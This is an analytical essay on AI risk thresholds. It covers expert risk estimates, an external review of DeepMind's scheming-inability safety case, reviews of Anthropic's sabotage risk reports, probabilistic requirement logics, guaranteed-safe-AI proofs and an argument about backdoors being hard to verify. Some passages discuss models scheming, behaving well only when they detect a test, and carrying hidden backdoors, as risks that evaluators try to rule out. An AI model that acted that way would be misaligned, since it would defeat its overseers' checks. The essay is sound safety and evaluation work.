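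Even a well-placed threshold needs a test that shows which side of it a model is on. An easy test can't do this, because a model just below the threshold and one far above it can both score near the top. By February, Anthropic's models scored near the top on most of its tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In August, ai.rud.is reports, the models also scored near the top on the best task-based tests, and the company kept its rating at "low" with noticeably less conviction.

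### Should risk thresholds decide anything?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the best-known case for using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. It argues that risk thresholds address what people care about. For example, one could limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. But the paper considers estimates of such likelihoods too unreliable to settle a release decision. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. It also argues that regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, because a private company has little standing to decide how much risk the public must bear.

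This division of labour still looks sensible, but some of the facts behind it have changed. Capability thresholds had the advantage that developers could evaluate them more reliably, but a survey of 16 employees is not obviously more reliable than a risk estimate. Researchers have meanwhile built quantitative risk models for several kinds of cyberattack. The EU Code now lets developers include risk estimates in their tiers, although it still requires them to define the tiers by capability. So far the companies have mostly not stated what level of risk is tolerable, which was the first step Koessler and colleagues recommended.

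In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, because thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

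A company that does not state its risk tolerance still reveals it through the safeguards it chooses to build, but outsiders have no stated tolerance to compare those safeguards with. Stating a tolerance also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revisions without clear justification.

Most of the researchers who assigned the scores work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for this style of risk management, and its staff helped design the scheme that the criteria follow. The researchers acknowledge that scoring was partly subjective and that they assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They think low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so lack of knowledge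 explains only part of the gap.

The California fine may even encourage vagueness. A regulator may be able to prove that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures against "severe" risks. Unless regulators insist on measurable conditions, the companies that make the most precise promises take on the most legal risk.

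### From a test score to a probability

A quantitative risk model tries to supply the missing link between a score and a probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Describe a harmful scenario.
2. Break it into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI.
4. Choose indicators of ability, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how a model with given scores would change each quantity.
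6. Combine the results into a statement such as "an X% chance of more than $Y in losses per year".

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The evidence about AI's ability comes from two tests, including Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions. The researchers asked human experts what a given score would mean for each quantity, using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. They also used language models as simulated experts. A computer then drew values at random from the estimates many times to produce a range of possible losses.

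Step 5 depends most on judgment. Tests don't measure the probability that a criminal succeeds, so an expert has to infer it. An invented ransomware example shows how much can depend on this estimate. Suppose gangs attack small firms 1,000 times a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. Expected harm without AI is then $10 million a year. Three experts see that a new model can solve a hacking task that takes a skilled person two hours, and each estimates how often attacks would succeed with its help.

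| Expert | Chance of success with the model | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | $12 million | $2 million |
| B | 10% | $20 million | $10 million |
| C | 25% | $50 million | $40 million |

A and C differ by a factor of about four on the chance of success, but by a factor of 20 on the marginal risk. Subtracting a baseline always magnifies relative disagreement, most of all when one expert thinks the model adds almost no risk.

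Whether the model passes can depend on how the company combines the estimates. Suppose the company permits at most $15 million of added harm. The model passes if the company uses the median estimate of 10%, which adds $10 million, but fails if it uses the mean of about 13.7%, which adds about $17 million. A threshold that relies on expert estimates is therefore incomplete until it includes a rule for combining them, preferably one chosen before anyone has seen the estimates.

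Simulating experts with a language model makes it easy to collect more estimates, but ten runs of one model are not independent. They will probably leave out the same considerations, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

The models are still useful because someone who disagrees with the result can see whether they dispute the number of attacks, the success rate or the damage, and can look for evidence on that point.

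### Reviewers who had to define "severe harm"

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers would reject. The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that they could not review it as written because it did not define "severe harm".

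In another paper, DeepMind had described the term as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It said that a fatal crash of a self-driving car falls short, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and that the permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies. It left society to decide everything in between, which is a reasonable view of who should set the standard and close to Koessler and colleagues' view of regulators. But nobody can check the claim until society has decided. The reviewers thought DeepMind should specify the scale of harm that its case covered.

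They therefore wrote their own definition, based on the RAISE Act and a risk scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. It falls at the lower end of the definitions in use.

| Source | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE bill as first passed, "critical harm" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
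| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, "severe harm" | more than 100 killed, or thousands of casualties | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, "severe harms" | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | unspecified | unspecified |

The reviewers, who took their account of the RAISE Act from Wikipedia, call it a New York City law, but it is a New York State law. Their figure of more than 50 people matches the amended act. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set the figure at 100 or more, so someone who compared their account with that bill would think they had misread it.

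Their own definition also has a slip, which is easy to find and fix because the definition uses numbers. The main text counts "100–1000 deaths" as severe harm, which taken literally would exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people. An appendix has the more sensible "greater than 100".

A definition of severe harm also lets readers check the rest of an argument. DeepMind's case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues offered two counterexamples in which ordinary mistakes were enough. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. At the trading firm Knight Capital, a bad software release in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike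 failure supports the reviewers' point because it exceeds their $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of that threshold and so was not severe harm by their own definition. Neither incident would qualify under OpenAI's definition on these figures.

Other parts of the claim besides "severe harm" were also unclear. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the bare model or also the tools and memory that engineers attach to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The strength of the claim also varied. DeepMind described the model in its abstract as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but claimed in its diagram of the argument that the model "could not" cause severe harm at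 all. A single possible route to severe harm would refute "could not" but might not refute "almost certainly incapable".

### Can an outsider check that a risk is "low"?

Anthropic's risk ratings are the best test so far of a positive-form claim under outside review. In their 2025 *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the risk of their models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. This helps a little by indicating which events count, but it explains one gradable term with two more, and readers still need a standard for "significant".

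Anthropic's August 2026 report, which gives the argument in more detail, concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they may add up to little more than one if they share a weakness, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The likelihood terms alone don't show whether the four claims are independent.

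Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report in October. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed passages from it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

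So two organisations agreed on "low" for partly different reasons. Risk may stay low as models improve if it is low because safeguards work, but if it is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do much damage, the rating could become wrong with the next release. Anthropic's readers could not tell this from the word "low".

The doubt about methods is more serious for anyone who wants to check the claim. A test supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. If Anthropic's methods would have produced "low" even if the claim were false, the result is weak evidence for the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues gave a useful, informed second opinion, but it isn't verification in NASA's sense, because Anthropic had not stated a limit that they could show the models had met.

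Outsiders who read only the public version had even less to go on. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from that version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had much better access for its November work on automated research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was published, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

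Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, than have them audit the claims that companies make now. Other scientists could then judge the evidence themselves and see which evaluators do careful work.

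### The case for words

One reasonable argument developers have for preferring "low" to a number is that a number would be falsely precise. If experts' estimates of marginal risk differ by a factor of 20, nobody knows the risk precisely enough to justify publishing a figure of 1.3 in 10,000. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues faced the same problem when they considered assigning numbers to the strength of DeepMind's evidence. They decided that the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another, so they used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

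The same reviewers had insisted on a figure for severe harm, and they were right both times. An author can state a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion exactly without data, because it is a choice about what the claim covers, but a probability is an estimate and should be no more exact than the evidence allows. An author who is unsure of the probability should still state the harmful event, the model version and the period.

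Another argument against numerical thresholds is that people game them. A company that has to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 can adjust its assumptions until the answer is 0.9 in 10,000. Test scores have a similar weakness. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. But a company can also game verbal ratings by choosing "low" over "moderate", and outsiders will find that harder to dispute. The risk of gaming is a reason to have someone other than the developer choose the test questions and the assumptions.

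The strongest argument against a fixed number is that it might soon become too strict or too lax, because criminals find new methods, other companies release new tools, and a model can become more dangerous in use without anyone retraining it. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts a similar defence of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy itself. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3 of the policy for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

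A company can state precisely where a threshold is and still be flexible about what to do after crossing it. It could publish a dated figure, then revise it publicly when the threats change. Anthropic already does part of this. Its August report lists the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new versions of two capability thresholds, so readers at least know that the thresholds have changed.

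A company could add a probability range to a rating such as "low." For example, it might write: "Low: we think there is between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the use of version 2.3 in the next six months will lead to an incident that kills more than 100 people." The top of this range is 100 times the bottom, which is wide enough to reflect the company's uncertainty. An outside reviewer who estimated 1 in 50 would know that they disagreed with the company.

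## Writing a threshold as a formula and checking it against a model

If a company promises "at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent ever sends an unapproved payment", it has specified an event, a number and a period, so engineers can write the promise as a formula in a logic of probability and time. If they also have a mathematical model of the agent, a program called a model checker can calculate whether the formula is true of that model. Unlike the theorem prover for comparatives, which derived statements from other statements, a model checker starts from a description of how a system behaves.

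### Probability and time in one formula

The standard logic for this purpose is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It treats a system as a set of states, such as "waiting", "working" and "harm", and the system moves between them in steps. A path is one possible sequence of states. Four operators describe what happens along a path:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
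| F a | a is true now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step ("always") |
| a U b | b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step until then |

A number attached to F can set a time limit, so F≤10 a means that a becomes true within ten steps. The operator P sets a limit on probability. For example, P≥0.99[F≤10 off] is true in a state if a system that starts there has at least a 99% chance of being off within ten steps. Whoever writes the formula has to choose between ≥ and >, a choice that English sentences often leave open.

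One P can also contain another:

P≥1[G(alarm → P≥0.99[F≤10 off])]

The arrow means "if ... then". The formula means that, with probability 1, at every step when the alarm is on, the system has at least a 99% chance of being off within ten steps.

### NASA's restricted English

Few engineers find such formulas easy to write. One remedy is a controlled natural language, a version of English with a restricted grammar and vocabulary. Researchers have proposed many of these for requirements, but *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, found that most had no software tool and little testing beyond small examples.

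NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does have software behind it. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended it to handle probabilities. A requirement in FRET now has up to seven fields:

| Field | Example | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in public_mode | applies to the whole run |
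| Condition | whenever dangerous | applies from the start of the scope |
| Component | Assistant | not allowed |
| "Shall" | shall | not allowed |
| Probability | with probability >= 0.999 | the probability must be 1 |
| Timing | at the next timepoint | "eventually" |
| Response | satisfy refused | not allowed |

If the author leaves the timing field blank, an assistant can answer a dangerous request today and still comply by refusing something next year. The word "whenever", which is new in this version, applies the requirement at every step where the condition is true. The older word "upon" applies it only when the condition becomes true, so five dangerous requests in a row would trigger it only once.

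FRET builds the formula from the inside out. For the example in the table, without its scope, the steps are:

1. The timing and response give X refused.
2. The probability gives P≥0.999[X refused].
3. The condition gives G(dangerous → P≥0.999[X refused]).
4. An outer operator completes it: P≥1[G(dangerous → P≥0.999[X refused])].

Adding "in public_mode" makes the formula several times longer, because it then has to describe the first and last step of every period in that mode.

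The developers proved that the translation always finishes and always produces a grammatical formula. The proof doesn't show that the formula means the same thing as the sentence, so they tested this on more than 7,000 small, randomly generated models. For each model, a separate program called an oracle worked out from the possible paths whether the requirement should be true, and the model checker PRISM evaluated FRET's formula. Any disagreement between the two results pointed to an error.

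They caught an error this way that would have been easy to miss by eye. In an early version, a requirement limited to a mode did not apply if the mode never ended, so an assistant left in public mode forever could have done anything. However, in the published description, the oracle compares the limit with the probability of each path separately, which is puzzling because PCTL adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the formula. The two methods can give different results for a word such as "eventually", when several paths lead to the response.

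Mavridou and colleagues then tried to express 391 existing requirements in FRET:

| Source of the requirements | Number | Expressible in FRET |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 survey of industrial requirements | 133 | 108 |
| Later papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark for model checkers | 38 | 30 |
| An aviation project with the aerospace company RTX | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 (85%) |

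The share is still 85% without the RTX requirements, which FRET's developers helped to write. But the sample already excluded requirements that need a different logic, such as limits on the long-run fraction of time a system spends in a state. Most of the failures involved time limits that FRET can't express, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units".

In the RTX project, the translation was automatic, but the researchers and the company still spent about 30 hours over several months confirming that 21 formulas meant what the engineers intended. Even so, in the English version of one published requirement, a runway detector must work with probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formula has 0.9999. A detector that missed 99 of every 100 intrusions would meet the English version. The formula is almost certainly what the engineers wanted. FRET translated the restricted sentence correctly, but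 it doesn't check that sentence against the original English.

### Which part of the sentence the probability covers

Probability causes a more serious problem when a requirement contains "if". Compare two sentences, reading "probability 0.999" as "probability at least 0.999":

- **Wide scope.** With probability 0.999, if a request is dangerous, the assistant refuses it.
- **Narrow scope.** If a request is dangerous, the assistant refuses it with probability 0.999.

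Many readers would take these as the same promise. Starting just before a request arrives, their formulas are:

Wide: P≥0.999[X(dangerous → X refused)]

Narrow: P≥1[X(dangerous → P≥0.999[X refused])]

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and the assistant never refuses anything. In logic, "if a request is dangerous, the assistant refuses it" counts as true of every harmless request, because the "if" part is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The probability in the wide formula is therefore

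1 − P(dangerous) × P(not refused, given dangerous) = 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999

and the wide requirement is true of an assistant with no safeguards at all. The narrow requirement is false, because the chance that this assistant refuses a dangerous request is 0.

FRET's developers considered three places for the probability field. Putting it at the start of the sentence would have given the wide reading. Putting it just before the response would have applied it only to a plain true-or-false statement, whose probability is always 0 or 1. They put it just before the timing, which gives the narrow reading when there is a condition.

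The wide reading is sometimes appropriate. R2 has wide scope because it limits the share of all requests, harmless ones included, that end in serious harm. That is a sensible way to limit the total harm from an assistant, but the limit is easier to meet when most users are harmless. Harmless users' requests don't reduce the share of an attacker's dangerous requests that end in serious harm. To limit that share, the company needs the narrow form.

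Wide scope can also be the stricter reading if it covers a long period. The table compares the assistant that never refuses with one that refuses 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, assuming that requests are independent. The limit is 0.999 throughout.

| What the probability covers | Never refuses | Refuses 999 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of one dangerous request (narrow) | 0, false | 0.999, true |
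| One request of any kind (wide) | 0.999, true | 0.999999, true |
| All of a month's million requests together (wide) | almost 0, false | 0.37, false |

The last row requires a 99.9% chance that no dangerous request gets through all month. The better assistant lets through one a month on average, so it fails. Moving "with probability 0.999" a few words to the left may therefore make the requirement almost trivial or almost impossible to meet, depending on whether the rest of the sentence is about one request or all of them.

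FRET's choice avoids one kind of vacuous truth, but the narrow formula can still be vacuously true in other ways. If the engineers forget to include dangerous requests in their model, the formula is true of any assistant. They can catch this omission by also checking P>0[F dangerous], which is true only if a dangerous request can occur.

### A model check by hand

Take a simple agent that works on a task in steps. At each step, it continues with probability 0.9, finishes with probability 0.0999 or causes harm with probability 0.0001. Once it has finished or caused harm, it stops. The company wants the chance that a task ever leads to harm to be at most 0.001:

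P≤0.001[F harm]

Let x be the chance of eventual harm while the agent is working. There are two ways for harm to happen. The agent can cause it at this step, with probability 0.0001, or continue with probability 0.9 and face the same chance x again. So:

x = 0.0001 + 0.9x

0.1x = 0.0001

x = 0.001

The agent's probability of harm is exactly 0.001, so it meets the limit. It would have failed if the requirement had been "below 0.001", or P<0.001[F harm]. A calculation on a model can distinguish between these two requirements, but no sample of real tasks could.

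A time limit changes the answer again. The chance of harm within n steps is 0.001 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ):

| Period | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.000100 |
| 10 steps | 0.000651 |
| 50 steps | 0.000995 |
| No limit | 0.001000 |

"Below 0.001 within n steps" is true for every n, but "below 0.001" with no time limit is false. Some software finds x by adding the contributions of successive steps until the total hardly changes. It stops slightly short of 0.001 and may wrongly report that x is below 0.001, so a threshold this close to x needs exact arithmetic.

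The result also depends on how long tasks take. This agent takes ten steps on average, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step becomes 1 in 1,000 per task. If a new version continued with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, tasks would take twice as long and the chance of eventual harm would double to 2 in 1,000. The new version would fail the threshold even though the risk per step had not increased.

An agent that did nothing would pass, so the company should also require P≥0.99[F finished]. The agent in the example finishes with probability 0.0999/0.1, or 0.999. This second requirement matters for agents based on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe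 routes.

Model checkers solve the same kind of equation, with one unknown for each state.

### Can language models do the translating?

Most requirements start as ordinary English, so one option is to have a language model write the formula. Researchers have tried for years to automate this translation. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) trained a translator on artificial pairs of sentences and formulas because there were so few real examples. The translator worked well for sentence patterns that were common in its training data.

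Dantas and colleagues reviewed studies they found in a May 2026 search. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into formulas had the right meaning, although most were grammatical. A grammatical formula with the wrong meaning is worse than an obvious error, because a model checker will accept it and return a result for the wrong property.

However, that figure is weak evidence about PCTL, because the models were translating into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, and models released since May may do better. The reviewers also gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. By contrast, FRET's developers report that translating into restricted English first made one of their projects noticeably more accurate, and they cite a study in which an intermediate step raised correctness by 18% to 43%. That study was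 about translating computer code, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be for requirements.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a way to catch mistranslations, called REACT. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists several possible readings of the English sentence in restricted English.
2. Software finds a concrete sequence of events that one reading allows and another forbids.
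3. The engineer accepts or rejects that sequence, which eliminates the wrong readings.
4. FRET turns the remaining reading into a formula.

This is a good use of a language model, since it makes the ambiguity visible and leaves the choice to someone who knows what the requirement is for. The proposal has no accuracy figures yet, and it would need an addition to handle the scope of a probability. Any individual sequence of events is judged the same way under the wide and narrow readings, because refusing a dangerous request is good and answering one is bad under both. The readings differ only in how often the bad sequence may happen and among which requests. To tell which reading the engineer means, the software would have to show them a small probabilistic model, such as the assistant that never refuses, and ask whether it should pass.

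If the language model never lists the intended reading, the engineer can't choose it, so someone should also test the final formula on a few systems that ought to fail it.

### What the proof assumes

A model check proves a result only about the model, using the numbers it is given. The worked example assumed that the agent's risk was 0.0001 per step. For a real agent, engineers would have to estimate this risk from tests, and the proof can be no more reliable than their estimate. The proof shows what the estimate implies for a whole task.

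*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such proofs need. It uses "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The paper names PCTL as one possible language for the specification.

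Their simplest treatment of error in the world model is a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99.9% for 10 steps but about 90% for 1,000. In the worked example, a task takes ten steps on average, so the same error adds a chance of up to about 0.001 that the model is wrong at some point during a task. Together with the 0.001 risk inside the model, the total risk could be as high as about 0.002, so the company can no longer show that its agent meets the requirement.

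Engineers can make the model more cautious by giving it ranges instead of exact numbers. If they know only that the agent continues with probability at most 0.9 and causes harm with probability at most 0.0001 at each step, the worst-case total probability of harm is still 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. The world model can include a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to check all of them. But a set wide enough to include everything a person might do with an assistant's advice probably includes some disastrous actions, and then no useful assistant passes.

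They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the AI needs to understand only the parts of the world along one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. Their stronger reply to critics is that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

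The specification may be harder still. In a model checker, "harm" is only a label on some of the states. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that measurable substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them. The rewritten R2, for example, counts hospital admissions. An assistant that persuaded sick people not to go to hospital would reduce that count while making them worse off. A proof that admissions stay below the limit would still be correct, but it would not cover harm to the people who stayed at home.

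The approach looks much more promising when the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and programs translated from one programming language to another with a proof that they still do the same thing. They also suggest a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model would be a model of the human body and the factors that affect disease. It is hard to see how anyone could check that model well enough to rely on the proof.

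### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has funded a programme based on these ideas. ARIA said the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part would develop languages and tools for world models and proofs, another would use advanced AI to build the models, and a third would apply the results.

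The programme has changed considerably since then. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the second phase of the machine-learning part from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped choosing a team for this work because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It expanded the work on tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a further shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director.

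ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a budget of £59 million and a current aim of using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems. Several theory projects have closed, but others are active, including one on probabilistic verification led by Radu Calinescu, who also worked on the FRET extension. Funding for cybersecurity projects is open.

The programme now focuses more on using AI to verify other systems and less on verifying AI itself. This is a sensible place to start, because it is far easier to define how a computer chip should behave than how a general assistant should. But success with chips would not show that anyone can give the same guarantees for an assistant.

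### Does complexity theory rule out such proofs?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of a highly capable AI is computationally intractable, even if the specification is perfect. The central proof is short:

1. Take a logical formula with m variables, each of which can be true or false. There are 2ᵐ ways to set them. The formula is a tautology if it is true for all of them.
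2. Build an AI that takes one of these settings as its input. It acts safely if the formula is true for that setting, and unsafely if not.
3. This AI is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.
4. A fast method for checking the safety of any AI would therefore be a fast method for recognising any tautology.

Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems where one counterexample can quickly prove the answer is "no". Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. The proof is sound within its scope and shows that a fast, general test for perfect safety probably doesn't exist.

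Yao also claims that allowing a small error rate doesn't help, but the proof covers only very small rates. If the formula is not a tautology, the AI is unsafe on at least 1 of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof works only for limits below 1 in 2ᵐ. For R2's limit of 1 in 10,000, m can be at most 13, which gives the AI at most 8,192 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

For a limit of 1 in a billion, m can be at most 29, which gives about 537 million inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, trying them all would take about six days. The intractable region shrinks as m grows, so the proof implies the opposite of Yao's claim that this limit falls within the region for any sufficiently complex system. For larger systems, deciding exactly which side of a limit the error rate is on can still be very hard, for reasons that this proof doesn't use. But an auditor who accepts a small margin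 and a small chance of being wrong can use a random sample whose size doesn't depend on m.

Another theorem in the paper is supposed to extend impossibility results from zero error to any positive error. Its proof treats the AIs that meet a looser limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. This is backwards, since every AI that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one.

The larger problem is that worst-case hardness only rules out a fast method that works for every possible AI, so a particular AI may still be easy to check. A rule that blocks payments above $500 without approval has only four cases, and checking the agent in the worked example took three lines of algebra. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, which Yao lists as one of the remaining options.

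Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider, because a capable AI with bad aims will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This treats two different worst cases as one. An attacker or AI looks for the worst input to a given system, and a proof about that system already covers every input. The theorem is about the system that is worst for the person checking it. Yao's reply is stronger if the AI can design that system itself, or if someone has deliberately hidden a flaw in it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

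Yao also has a theorem about backdoors, but illustrates it with a poor example. The AI in the example behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about once in a million times. A backdoor triggered by a single secret phrase would have been a much better example.

Many hardness claims in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Those claims lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published its own refutation, a method that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Yao's central theorem still holds, because it shows only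 that checking safety is at least as hard as recognising tautologies, without assuming how long either takes. The theorem about backdoors relies on a cryptographic assumption instead, which the refutation doesn't by itself overturn.

Some of Yao's broader statements are now less well supported. The paper's summary describes safety as becoming "exponentially harder" to prove, and a diagram shows the computation needed for verification growing exponentially. The theorem never established this, and the usual reason for believing it was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new methods for 3-SAT also recognise tautologies of the corresponding form, since a formula is a tautology exactly when no assignment makes its negation true. They may still be far too slow for a large AI system, because a method can be faster than exponential but impractical.

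## Combining component thresholds into a system threshold

Checking a large system as a whole is hard, so engineers often set a limit for each part and check the parts separately. This works only if the whole system meets its limit whenever every part meets its own. Whether that is true depends on how the parts are connected and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Two parts, two arrangements

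Suppose the new assistant advises patients about medicines. One component looks up the dose, and another translates the answer into the patient's language. A mistake by either can injure someone, so both must work correctly. Engineers say such parts are in series. The company also has two filters that check every answer. Each filter is a backup for the other, because a harmful answer gets through only if both miss it.

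Let A be the event that one part fails on a request and B the event that the other part does. For a filter, failing means that it would let a harmful answer through. Then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the requests on which both parts fail twice, so the last term subtracts them once. This overlap can't be negative, and it can't be larger than the smaller of P(A) and P(B). For rare failures, this gives the best and worst cases when nobody knows how the failures are related:

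Both parts needed: the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(system fails) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Either part enough: 0 ≤ P(system fails) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If each part has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, it fails on an average of 100 of the month's million requests.

| How the failures overlap | System failures per million, both parts needed | System failures per million, either part enough |
|---|---|---|
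| Both parts fail on the same requests | 100 | 100 |
| Failures are independent | 199.99 | 0.01 |
| The parts never fail on the same request | 200 | 0 |

If two filters each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the system needs both to work, its failure probability is between 1 and 2 in 10,000, and wrongly assuming that the filters fail independently makes almost no difference. If the system needs only one of them to work, its failure probability is between 0 and 1 in 10,000, and it is 1 in 100 million only if the failures are independent. Wrongly assuming independence in this case could make the system look 10,000 times safer than it is.

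The upper limit for parts in series extends to any number of parts. It is called the union bound:

P(at least one of n parts fails) ≤ P(part 1 fails) + ... + P(part n fails)

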